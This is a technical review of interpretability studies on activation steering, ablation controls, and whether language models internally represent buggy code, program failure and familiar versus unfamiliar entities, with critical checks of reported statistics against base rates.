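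Steering can also have a different kind of effect at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose top-activating passages were disclaimers about being an AI. They asked the model open questions about what interested it, and 97 per cent of its unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. They then steered against the feature by about a quarter of the activation's typical length. The steered answers were as fluent as the unsteered ones, and the share containing a disclaimer fell to 61 per cent, as the feature's label would suggest. But every answer was now written as a collective "we", up from 6 per cent without steering, a change that could not have been predicted from the label.

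*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated some of Anthropic's experiments using Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked in many examples. Steering a coffee feature, for instance, changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But results depended on the layer, the strength and the prompt. Steering a tennis feature at low strength changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at twice that strength.

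Even when steering changes the output as expected, it may only have made certain words more likely. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built steering directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. On new questions with the same lettering, steering shifted the scores towards the intended answer by an average of 4.63 across four models. When they changed the lettering so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the same directions still shifted the scores towards the original letters, by 3.00, and slightly away from the intended meaning (−0.33).

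To locate the cause, Gao and colleagues split each direction into two parts, using the same kind of subtraction as weight orthogonalisation. One part lay along the directions that most affect the scores of the answer letters, and the other was the remainder. The first part had only 15.4 per cent of the squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. On a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions, however, steering followed the meaning more than the letters.

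With free text, a "sarcasm" direction might likewise just promote phrases such as "oh great" and "yeah, right". A reader would call the output sarcastic even if the direction had no connection with what the speaker meant. Prompts that separate the word from the concept can reveal this. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature labeled "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin". When they steered against it on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The meaning stayed the same, so the feature probably represents the letters "coff".

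### Explaining an ablation effect

If ablating a direction spoils an output, the model needed something along that direction to produce it, but that might be a general ability. For example, a model that can no longer recognise sarcasm after an ablation may have lost the ability to follow a conversation.

A feature can matter even if ablating it changes little, because other parts of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. In their worked example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because changes elsewhere in the model make up the other 0.3. They found compensation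 in several model families, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain all this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one does. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution E followed a straight line:

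E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the neurons carry the signal for the opposite answer. In 52 of the 68 cases γ was negative, which means the direction opposed the neurons' effect all along.

In an invented example, a neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later direction has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model, the later direction contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so the total is 3. Without the neuron's signal, it contributes 1, so the total is 1. The score falls by only 2, although the neuron supplied 5, because removing the neuron's signal also removes the −3 it caused in the later direction. This looks like repair, even though nothing has switched on to replace the neuron.

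The only direct support for this account comes from one true-or-false task and one well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words about truth. The account still gives a reason for caution when comparing ablation studies. Researchers ablate a component by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt. These methods remove different amounts of signal, which also vary between prompts, so two studies can disagree about a component simply because they ablated it differently.

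Testing features one at a time can also miss what they do, because features can compensate for one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen3 1.7B that all seemed to concern philosophy of mind. When they steered against each one separately, the model's soup recipe, explanation of a car engine and description of changing a tyre stayed intact. When they steered against all three at once, the engine explanation became repetitive, and some recipes kept their layout but listed meaningless codes instead of ingredients.

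### Controls

A result like that needs a comparison, because a large enough push in any direction will damage the output. The comparison has to match the size of the push, and the same steering strength can be a small push in one model and a large one in another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered activations with a typical length of about 1,577 in Qwen and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they set the strength of their random directions to distort Qwen's activations about as much as the three features did. The random directions produced the meaningless codes in 6 of 2,400 outputs, compared with 7 of 72 for the three features.

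However, the random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. Other real features are a stricter control, because a random direction is unlikely to match anything the model uses. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried five other sets of three features at the same strength. None of the 360 outputs contained the codes, but 8 to 54 per cent of each set's outputs were broken in other ways. The appearance of the codes, rather than damage in general, is therefore the evidence that the original features have a special role, though it rests on only seven outputs.

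A test should also cover a range of strengths and check the fluency of the text at each one. In Qwen, steering towards a feature for AI disclaimers reduced them from 88 to 34 per cent of answers, apparently replacing them with philosophical musing. A standard check for broken text flagged none of the steered answers, but only 12 of 96 passed a stricter check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 unsteered answers. For another feature, philosophical vocabulary fell at the highest strength because 89 per cent of the outputs were loops or word salad, not because the topic had changed. If a model seems to lose its sarcasm under steering, a test should first check that it is still writing sensible sentences.

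Testing a model on unrelated tasks helps to show whether an intervention is specific, but only if the intervention also had its intended effect. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, steering strengths between −5 and 5 hardly changed scores on a broad test of knowledge. Ronge and colleagues note that the scores might have stayed stable because steering the features had very little effect.

Finally, the effect should carry over to prompts that weren't used to find the feature or choose the steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen repeated their disclaimer experiment on eight new questions and saw the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues' relettered questions are a harder test because they change the cue that the direction might have tracked.

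### An attention head that failed to transfer

A set of experiments on attention heads shows how much can depend on the last control. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for heads responsible for simple tasks, such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and adding or subtracting clock times, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke wanted to see whether heads that passed the usual tests carried the requested computation in a form that would work in another prompt.

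For clock times, Quirke found five attention heads in Qwen2.5 7B that looked like strong candidates. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. A simple classifier could recover information about the task from the heads' outputs. Quirke then ablated the leading head and restored its original output at the prompt tokens, which repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6 per cent, so the head mattered mainly while the model was processing the question. These results suggest that the head signals whether to add or subtract, but they do not establish it.

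If the head's output carried information specific to addition, moving it from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should make the model more likely to add. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer did rise, by 1.209. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, the corresponding rise was 1.338. The head's output had therefore carried over something broad about the prompt and nothing specific to addition, which the first figure alone would not have revealed.

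The other cases had similar results. Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the tests of ablation, decoding and repair, and none of them transferred a computation cleanly. Some had almost no effect in the new prompt, some had an effect in the wrong direction, and the rest did no better than their controls. Researchers could test a feature for buggy code in the same way, by moving its activity from a faulty program into a matching correct one, checking whether the model then judges the correct program faulty, and comparing the result with a transfer between two correct programs.

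Quirke leaves open whether the models have a transferable state of this kind. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it looked only at attention heads. The method might also have missed such a state. In one check, Quirke took a direction already known to represent a task and added it on prompts that didn't specify the task, and success rose from 27 to 80 per cent. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Overriding an explicit request worked in a tiny model trained for the purpose, but only one of three training runs produced a state strong enough to test.

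## Are there features for buggy code?

A feature for buggy code could respond to a fault in code the model is reading, or it could predict that code the model is about to write will fail. Evidence for one kind is weak evidence for the other, because there is no fault to detect before the code is written. A predictive feature can only reflect the problem and how well the model is likely to handle it.

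### The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues noticed feature 1M/1013764 ("1M" refers to the SAE with about a million units) in 2024, while looking at a short Python session. The function `add(left, right)` returned `left + rihgt`, and the feature was active almost continuously once the misspelt variable appeared. The same misspelling activated it in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence containing "turn rihgt". It was also active on `1 / 0` and on a call to print "hello" minus one times. In a large text sample, it responded to overflowing arrays, false assertions such as `1==2`, attempts to add a string to an integer, and writes to a null pointer.

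The researchers then steered the feature. When they clamped it at three times its observed maximum on a correct version of `add`, the model invented an error message with the false explanation that Python could not add two integers. When they clamped it at minus five times its maximum on the misspelt version, the model predicted that `add(1, 2)` would print 3, as if the function worked. When they then added a new input prompt at the end of the session, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

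Templeton and colleagues call the rewriting result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt. They do not claim that the feature covers all errors in code, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error. Clamping the feature at minus five times its maximum also puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself, because an SAE feature is never below zero in ordinary use. Clamping it at zero would test more directly whether the model needs the feature to anticipate the error.

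At least two labels fit these results. The feature may represent a mistake in the code or the expectation that an error message will come next. The misspelling tests in Python, C and Scheme all used terminal sessions, where an error message from the interpreter or compiler would normally follow. An error message would not normally follow a typo in walking directions. The steering results fit the second label just as well as the first, since raising the feature's activation produced an error message and lowering it prevented one.

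A logic error that runs without complaint would help distinguish a feature for mistakes from a feature for expected error messages. If `add` returned `left - right`, for example, Python would print −1 and continue, so only the feature for mistakes should be active. Templeton and colleagues describe no example of this kind. The misspelt variable, the division by zero and the false assertion all stop the program. An overflowing array in C can go unnoticed, but it is a well-known type of error with a recognisable form. The closest case is the call to print "hello" minus one times. With an ordinary Python loop, as in their example, the function prints nothing and raises no error, which counts somewhat against the error-message label. But the odd value is visible in the call itself, and spotting it does not require working out what the program was supposed to do.

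Sonnet did have some of the information needed to catch a logic error. Another feature, 1M/697189, was active on the names of functions that perform addition. It was active on `bar` when `bar` added its arguments or called another function that added, but inactive when `bar` multiplied its arguments. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at five times its maximum, the model treated a function that multiplied 1 by 2 as if it added them, and gave the answer 3. A model that tracks what a function computes could in principle detect that one called `add` subtracts. This doesn't show that feature 1M/1013764 would respond to the mismatch, but a few more prompts could have tested that.

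### Security flaws

Many security flaws are silent faults, because a vulnerable program usually works as intended until someone attacks it. Templeton and colleagues found an unsafe-code feature, 1M/570621, by contrastive selection: they fitted a linear classifier to the SAE's activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, then looked at which features separated the two groups. When they clamped the feature at five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for some text, so copying the text ran past the end of the reserved memory. The program also failed to release that memory. Code like this often runs normally, so the experiment links the feature to a silent fault, though in code the model writes.

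More recent work suggests that "unsafe code" is several different properties. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) trained linear probes on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B for five types of weakness. At the best layer for each type, a probe separated safe from vulnerable code with 71 to 87 per cent accuracy. That layer was between the 9th and 11th for four types, but was the last layer for faulty checking of security certificates. Results for individual attention heads varied even more between types. For certificate checking, 960 heads, nearly all in the model, gave a probe accuracy of at least 65 per cent. No head reached that accuracy for path traversal, where an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside its own folder.

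One possible reason is that some flaws are easier to see in the code's text than others. A program can switch off certificate checking with a single setting such as `verify=False`, which a probe could detect from the words alone. A path traversal flaw usually depends on whether the program cleaned up a file name before using it, perhaps many lines earlier. High accuracy on the first kind of flaw would be weak evidence that a model represents the second.

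### Buggy and repaired Java functions

Researchers can test for less obvious faults by comparing programs from before and after a repair. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used three collections of these pairs: 488 bugs from established open-source projects (Defects4J), 90 from more recent projects (GitBug-Java) and 162 that researchers had inserted into programming exercises (a Java version of HumanEval). They ran the functions through GPT-2 Small and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and recorded how strongly the features of existing SAEs activated. For each feature, they averaged the absolute difference in strength between the buggy and repaired versions. They gave the features with the largest differences to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

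The best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on HumanEval. Melo and colleagues compared their method with classifiers based on word frequencies and with three language models they had trained further for the task, including GraphCodeBERT, which is designed for code. The classifiers using Gemma's SAE features beat these baselines on all three collections.

The base rate gives another baseline. Half the functions are buggy, so a classifier that always answered "buggy" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and its F1 would be

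2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The best result on HumanEval is therefore no better than giving the same answer every time. The 0.89 is well above this baseline, but the test set was a fifth of 90 pairs, or about 36 functions, so a single function changes accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points. The fully trained baselines also had little training data, only about 144 functions. Defects4J is larger, with about 195 test functions, and its score of 0.76 is probably the most reliable evidence that the features carry some information about which version is buggy.

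It is less clear what that information is. The selection rule uses absolute differences, so it picks features whose activity rises or falls when someone repairs a function. Repairs often add a check or move a line, so a feature for `if` statements could rank highly without any consistent connection to bugs. One of the paper's own examples has a similar problem. A function that builds a database address adds a slash even when no database name follows, which is a real logic error. Feature 6111 in GPT-2 Small is more active around the operations that join pieces of text, and Melo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can locate the critical code. But the repaired function joins text in much the same way, so the feature may be responding to the joining of text rather than to the error.

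The example Melo and colleagues chose from Gemma is a feature at layer 0, where only the first layer has run, so it is likely to depend heavily on individual tokens and their neighbours. They acknowledge that their results may reflect superficial patterns, and they cite work in which SAEs produced interpretable-looking features even for models with random weights. Running the same classifiers on a randomly initialised Gemma would show how much of the score depends on what the model has learned.

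### Predicting failure before the code exists

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) is the most detailed SAE study of correctness. It tests whether a feature can predict that the model's own program will fail. Tahimic and Cheng gave Gemma 2 2B about 1,000 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and the line "# Solution:". They recorded the SAE features active on the last token of the prompt, let the model write its program, and counted the program as correct if it passed all three tests. The model solved 29.9 per cent of the problems.

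They borrowed their method from a study of whether models recognise the people and things in a question. First, they discarded features that were active on more than 2 per cent of a sample of general text. Using half the problems, they then searched all 26 layers for the features most closely related to the outcome, with two measures. The t-statistic compares average strengths. For a feature that predicts failure, it is

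t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₀²/N₀)

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's strength on failed problems, m₀ and s₀ are those for passed problems, and N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of problems. The separation score ignores strength and compares how often the feature is active at all. If a feature were active on 60 per cent of passed problems and 38 per cent of failed ones, its score would be 0.22, about the highest they found. They used the t-statistic to choose features for prediction and the separation score to choose features for steering.

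A search over more than 400,000 features, about 16,000 per layer, will find some high values by luck. Even if no feature were related to correctness, the largest of 400,000 independent t-statistics would be about 4.7. The chosen features had values of 5.1 for success and 5.7 for failure. The formula also favours features that are rarely active, because Tahimic and Cheng calculated the means and standard deviations only from problems where the feature was active, but divided by the total number of problems. The chosen features therefore have to be judged by how they did on new problems.

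There, the failure feature had an F1 of 0.821 and the success feature 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly and has no matching representation of correct code. They suggest using the failure feature to flag programs for developers to review.

The F1 scores do not support this, given the base rate. If a share p of the problems belongs to a class, always predicting that class gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The model failed 70.1 per cent of the problems, so always predicting failure gives an F1 of 0.824.

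| Model | Prediction | Share of problems | Reported F1 | F1 of always giving this answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Fail | 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Pass | 29.9% | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | Fail | 61.6% | 0.772 | 0.762 |

The failure feature does slightly worse than the constant answer. The success feature does slightly better than its own constant answer, though Tahimic and Cheng consider it unsuccessful. After instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant, the failure feature is ahead of the constant answer by only 0.01.

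Tahimic and Cheng report a recall of 0.985 and a precision of 0.703 for the failure feature. If the test problems had the same pass rate as the whole set, 701 of every 1,000 programs would fail. An alarm based on this feature would flag about 690 of them, but also about 292 of the 299 programs that work. A developer would have to review about 982 programs, and a flagged program would be hardly more likely to fail than one picked at random. The success feature is more selective. It would pick out about 684 programs, of which 36 per cent would pass, compared with 16 per cent of the rest.

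Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, which is better than guessing but weak. Their F1 scores differ greatly mainly because failures were more than twice as common as successes. The base rate may also explain why the failure feature's F1 rose to 0.986 when Tahimic and Cheng made the model's choice of words more random, since more randomness makes more programs fail. They took the rise as evidence that anomalies stay detectable, but if 97 per cent of programs failed, predicting failure every time would give an F1 of about 0.985.

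Their description of what the feature detects also has a weakness. They base their claim that it responds to signs of missing values on the tokens it promotes most, which include "none", "None" and "NONE". As with the irony feature on Neuronpedia, a list of promoted tokens does not show what activates the feature.

### Steering towards correct code

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose a different feature, which was active more often on problems the model went on to solve. They added its direction at the strength that fixed the most failing programs. In one example, the model had to count how often each character appears in a string. Its original program had a logic error that set every count to zero but would have run without an error message. The steered program counted correctly.

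Overall, steering fixed 4.04 per cent of the failing programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the working ones. For every 1,000 problems, steering would fix about 28 of the 701 failing programs and break about 44 of the 299 working ones, so the number of working programs would fall from 299 to about 283.

Tahimic and Cheng compared the steered model with an unsteered one and with a model steered equally hard towards a control feature unrelated to correctness. They report that the corrections were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Beating the unsteered model means little, because it repeats its original programs and so fixes none of them, whereas almost any disturbance will fix a few borderline programs and break a few others. In a separate experiment, Tahimic and Cheng removed the control feature's direction from the model's weights, and 5.5 per cent of failing programs started to work while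 19.0 per cent of working ones stopped. This is a different kind of intervention, but the ratio between the two figures is almost the same as for steering.

To avoid breaking working programs, Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the failure feature predicts an error. But that feature flags about 98 per cent of all problems, including nearly all those the model solves. If steering were equally likely to break any working program, this rule would reduce breakages from about 44 to about 43 in 1,000.

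Steering towards incorrect code did not work as intended. The feature with the highest separation score for failure promotes variations of the word "eight", and at the chosen strength the model just repeated the digit 8.

Removing the correct-code direction from the weights had a much larger effect, breaking 83.6 per cent of the working programs, compared with 19.0 per cent for the control direction. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model needs the direction to generate correct code. But the outputs often became comments or empty strings. If the edit had removed only the model's representation of correctness, the model would presumably still write programs, but worse ones. The feature also promotes spaces, tabs and comment markers, so it may have more to do with starting and laying out code than with making it correct. A useful follow-up would count how many of the new outputs were valid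 Python, and use a control direction that is strongly active where the model starts to write. No later version of the paper appears to have added such a test.

### Newer models and the difficulty of the problem

Probes on newer models predict failure much better than these single SAE features. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 444 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. As in the Gemma study, the activation came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A linear probe on these activations predicted whether the first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881 averaged over 50 random splits of the problems.

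Longer prompts tend to come with harder problems, so Di Cicco checked how much of the probe's performance was due to length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To remove any linear effect of length, Di Cicco then used regression to estimate how each entry of the activation varied with length and subtracted the estimate. The probe still scored 0.842. This rules out length as the main explanation, but not difficulty, since a problem can be hard without being long.

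Di Cicco's problems came from three tiers, easy, medium and hard, and a probe that detected only the tier could do well. Suppose that each tier had the same number of problems and that the model passed 80 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. These invented figures match the model's actual overall pass rate of 40 per cent, and ranking the problems by tier alone would then give an AUROC of 0.82. Subtracting the effect of tier in the same way as that of length would show how much the probe picks up beyond the tier.

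Whatever controls are used, a probe at the end of the prompt can't detect what goes wrong in a particular attempt. If a model attempts the same problem ten times, the activation at that point is identical each time, even if six programs work and four do not. The probe can only estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem. The same is true of the features that Tahimic and Cheng tested. Such estimates may be useful for deciding which tasks to give to a stronger model or a person.

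Klassert's (2026) master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used probes to read the activations of four open-weight models as they generated code. In the best settings on LiveCodeBench, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.96. The F1 is hard to interpret without the base rate, since always predicting the positive class would score 0.96 if 92 per cent of cases belonged to it. The AUROC does not have this problem, although differences in difficulty could contribute to the score. Probes that read a single token did best, and more complex probes that read the whole sequence gave no consistent improvement. Performance often fell when Klassert applied the probes to other kinds of task.

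### Comparing programs for the same problem

Comparing programs written for the same problem rules out difficulty as an explanation for a result. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a choice of four programs for each problem, one correct and three wrong. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and a wrong program steps through the odd positions. It runs normally and looks reasonable, so it is the kind of logic error missing from the examples for Sonnet's code-error feature. CodeLlama 7B assigned this program a higher probability than the correct one, but a direction in the model's activations ranked the correct one higher.

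Subtracting a model's activations for wrong programs from those for right ones gives a set of differences, and the direction is the main axis along which these vary. On BigCodeBench, a set of realistic tasks that use software libraries, using this direction to choose a program gave the right one 50 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Asking the models how confident they were in each program gave the right one 25 to 41 per cent of the time with the better of two prompts. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability was right only 5 to 6 per cent of the time.

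That last figure is far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which points to a flaw in the comparison. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models wrote all the incorrect ones. Code by other language models was evidently more predictable to the tested models than the reference solutions were. A direction could therefore separate the two groups by style, without representing correctness. Style is less of a concern in a second experiment, which used the direction to choose among programs that one model had generated. On BigCodeBench, the best version raised the pass rate by an average of 51.1 per cent relative to a single attempt, while choosing at random raised it by 32.5 per cent. The direction seems to carry some information about correctness, but its advantage is smaller than the multiple-choice results suggest.

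To isolate the fault, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues made one small edit to each of a set of correct programs in a follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026). They replaced `and` with `or`, for example, changed a constant or deleted a statement, and kept only edits that made the program fail its tests. A difference-of-means direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3 per cent accuracy on BigCodeBench. When they used the same direction to choose among the original four programs, it was right only 19.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A direction fitted to the original kind of program reached 56.7 per cent.

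Part of the drop came from using the layer that best separated the edited pairs, which was not the best layer for choosing among independent programs. Selecting the layer on the benchmark instead raised the score to 32.9 per cent. On HumanEval, a set of simpler problems, the direction transferred much better and scored 47.6 per cent, against 52.8 per cent for a direction fitted to the original programs. To check whether the direction relied on surface cues, Ribeiro and colleagues had a language model rewrite the faulty programs with different names and structure while keeping the fault. Adding these rewrites to the pairs hardly changed any result.

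They conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself differs from judging an independent attempt, because independent attempts can differ in algorithm and structure as well as in the fault. Style may also contribute. A reference solution and its edited copy share a style, so a direction fitted to such pairs can't use stylistic differences. The edits may also leave cues. Deleting a statement, the most common edit on BigCodeBench at about 31 per cent, can leave a variable undefined, which is a surface error like the misspelling "rihgt". Replacing a condition with `True` produces code that few people would write. An accuracy of 83.3 per cent on such pairs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model follows the program's logic.

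Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied diffusion language models, which start with a masked sequence and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They compared programs that the same model had written for the same problem, so the probes could not rely on difficulty or authorship to tell whether a program was correct. In six models, the best probes had an AUROC between about 0.68 and 0.82. For a harder test, they made small changes to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and matched the kinds of change in the passing and failing versions. A probe for one of the models, DiffuCoder 7B, then scored 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. This is some of the better evidence that a model's activations reflect silent logic errors, though the effect is modest.

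Miglani and colleagues also found that the models' output probabilities were about as informative as the probes. For DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and a simple measure of the model's certainty about each token scored 0.838, though on only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and the model's probability for the program scored 0.703. This seems to contradict Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, who found probabilities almost useless in another test of Qwen2.5-Coder. The results probably differ because that test was multiple-choice and compared programs from different sources. When one model has written all the candidates, a low probability is more likely to indicate a problem with the program than an unfamiliar style.

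### From detecting a fault to repairing it

Steering did not help Miglani and colleagues improve DiffuCoder's code. The model passed 43.3 per cent of tasks without steering and an average of 42.9 per cent when steered in random directions. Steering towards the probe's direction for passing programs reduced the pass rate to 38.8 per cent, and steering away from it reduced the rate to 29.8 per cent. In a second experiment, they steered only the positions that the model had not yet filled in, and it solved 15 of 30 tasks, the same as without steering. They also trained a separate direction to make the reference solutions more probable. With that direction, the model solved 5 of the 30 tasks, and the number of programs that compiled fell from 26 to 9.

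The asymmetry resembles that of Tahimic and Cheng, who found it much easier to break working programs than to fix failing ones. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse to guide repairs. One program may need a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm, and a single direction cannot specify both. Alternatively, the later layers may be unable to use the information in the form the probe reads. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) makes the general point that an outside classifier may recover an answer from an activation even if the model's remaining layers cannot.

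Locating the fault would be a step towards more specific repairs. Klassert had a language model fix incorrect programs and labelled the lines it changed as faulty. Probes trained on these labels were much worse at finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs than at judging whole programs. They did better when a program was already known to be wrong. In the best setting, a faulty line was among the three highest-ranked lines 81 per cent of the time. How good this is depends on the length of the programs, since picking three lines at random from a ten-line program with one faulty line would include it 30 per cent of the time.

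## Are there features for whether the model knows the answer?

Tahimic and Cheng took their method for code from earlier work on factual questions. A language model asked about an obscure person may say that it doesn't know, or it may hallucinate, inventing an answer and stating it as fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024, for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that show whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. A model could recognise a name without knowing the answer, just as a person can recognise a city's name without knowing its elevation. Much of the later evidence depends on this difference.

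### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity (a named person or thing) as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that a model can guess some facts about an entity it doesn't know, so the labels are imperfect.

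They then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name and calculated the separation score that Tahimic and Cheng later borrowed. In this study, the score is the share of known entities on which a feature is active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for unknown-entity features. Each feature has one score for each of the four entity types, and Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score. A feature that scores 0.5 on all four types therefore ranks above one that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs, because the second may only detect famous athletes. As in the code study, they excluded features active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers of both models.

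The top two features in Gemma 2 2B distinguish some very similar names. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A feature for film titles or for the word "submarine" could not distinguish these names.

As a further check, the researchers used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53 per cent of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active on 6, 22 and 13 per cent. This is the expected pattern, but at least 41 per cent of the titles activated neither feature in Gemma 2 2B. Some new songs may share a title with an old one, which would partly explain why the unknown-entity feature was not active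 on more of them. Even so, an inactive unknown-entity feature is not reliable evidence that the model recognises a song.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features only mark how predictable a token is, because familiar names are easier to predict. After "Michael Jor", for example, a model gives "dan" a high probability. On general web text, they found negligible correlations between a feature's strength and the probability of the token. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and 0.000 for the unknown-entity feature.

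A correlation of 0.067 is less reassuring than it looks, because the known-entity feature was active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens. If its strength were the same whenever it was active, the gap in predictability between those tokens and the rest, in standard deviations, would be

0.067 / √(0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.87

which is a large difference. The same calculation gives 0.66 for Gemma 2 9B but less than 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Predictability is therefore a poor explanation of the unknown-entity feature, but it may explain part of what the known-entity feature does in Gemma. Comparing known and unknown names that are equally predictable would be a better test.

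### Making a model refuse

To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". They steered at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

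Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100 per cent for every type of entity. It also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. These features came from SAEs trained on the base model, so instruction tuning seems to have made use of features the base model already had.

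The steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they were added to. If the two were perpendicular, the original activation would make up only a fifth of the result's squared length, 1 / (1 + 2²). To control for the size of the added vector, Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random SAE features at the same layer and strength. The unknown-entity feature can also have an effect at lower strengths. Without steering, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of the basketball player Leo Barnhorst. The model began to refuse at a strength of 200, roughly the activation's own length or a little less. At 500, within the main experiment's range, it called him a professional soccer player instead of refusing.

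Weight orthogonalisation is better evidence than steering that the model uses the unknown-entity direction at ordinary strengths, because it removes the direction instead of adding a large vector. Refusals fell sharply after the researchers removed the direction from the model's weights. However, the ten random features were a control only for steering, and the matching control for this edit would have been to remove a random direction.

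The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, steering with the unknown-entity feature made "Yes" less likely for known entities, and steering with the known-entity feature made "Yes" slightly more likely for unknown ones. But even without steering, the model leaned towards "Yes" for entities it knew nothing about.

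### How the features affect recall

Ferrando and colleagues also traced how Gemma retrieves a fact. Early attention heads combine the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads then copy facts from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For "Kawhi Leonard", for example, one later head promotes "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers".

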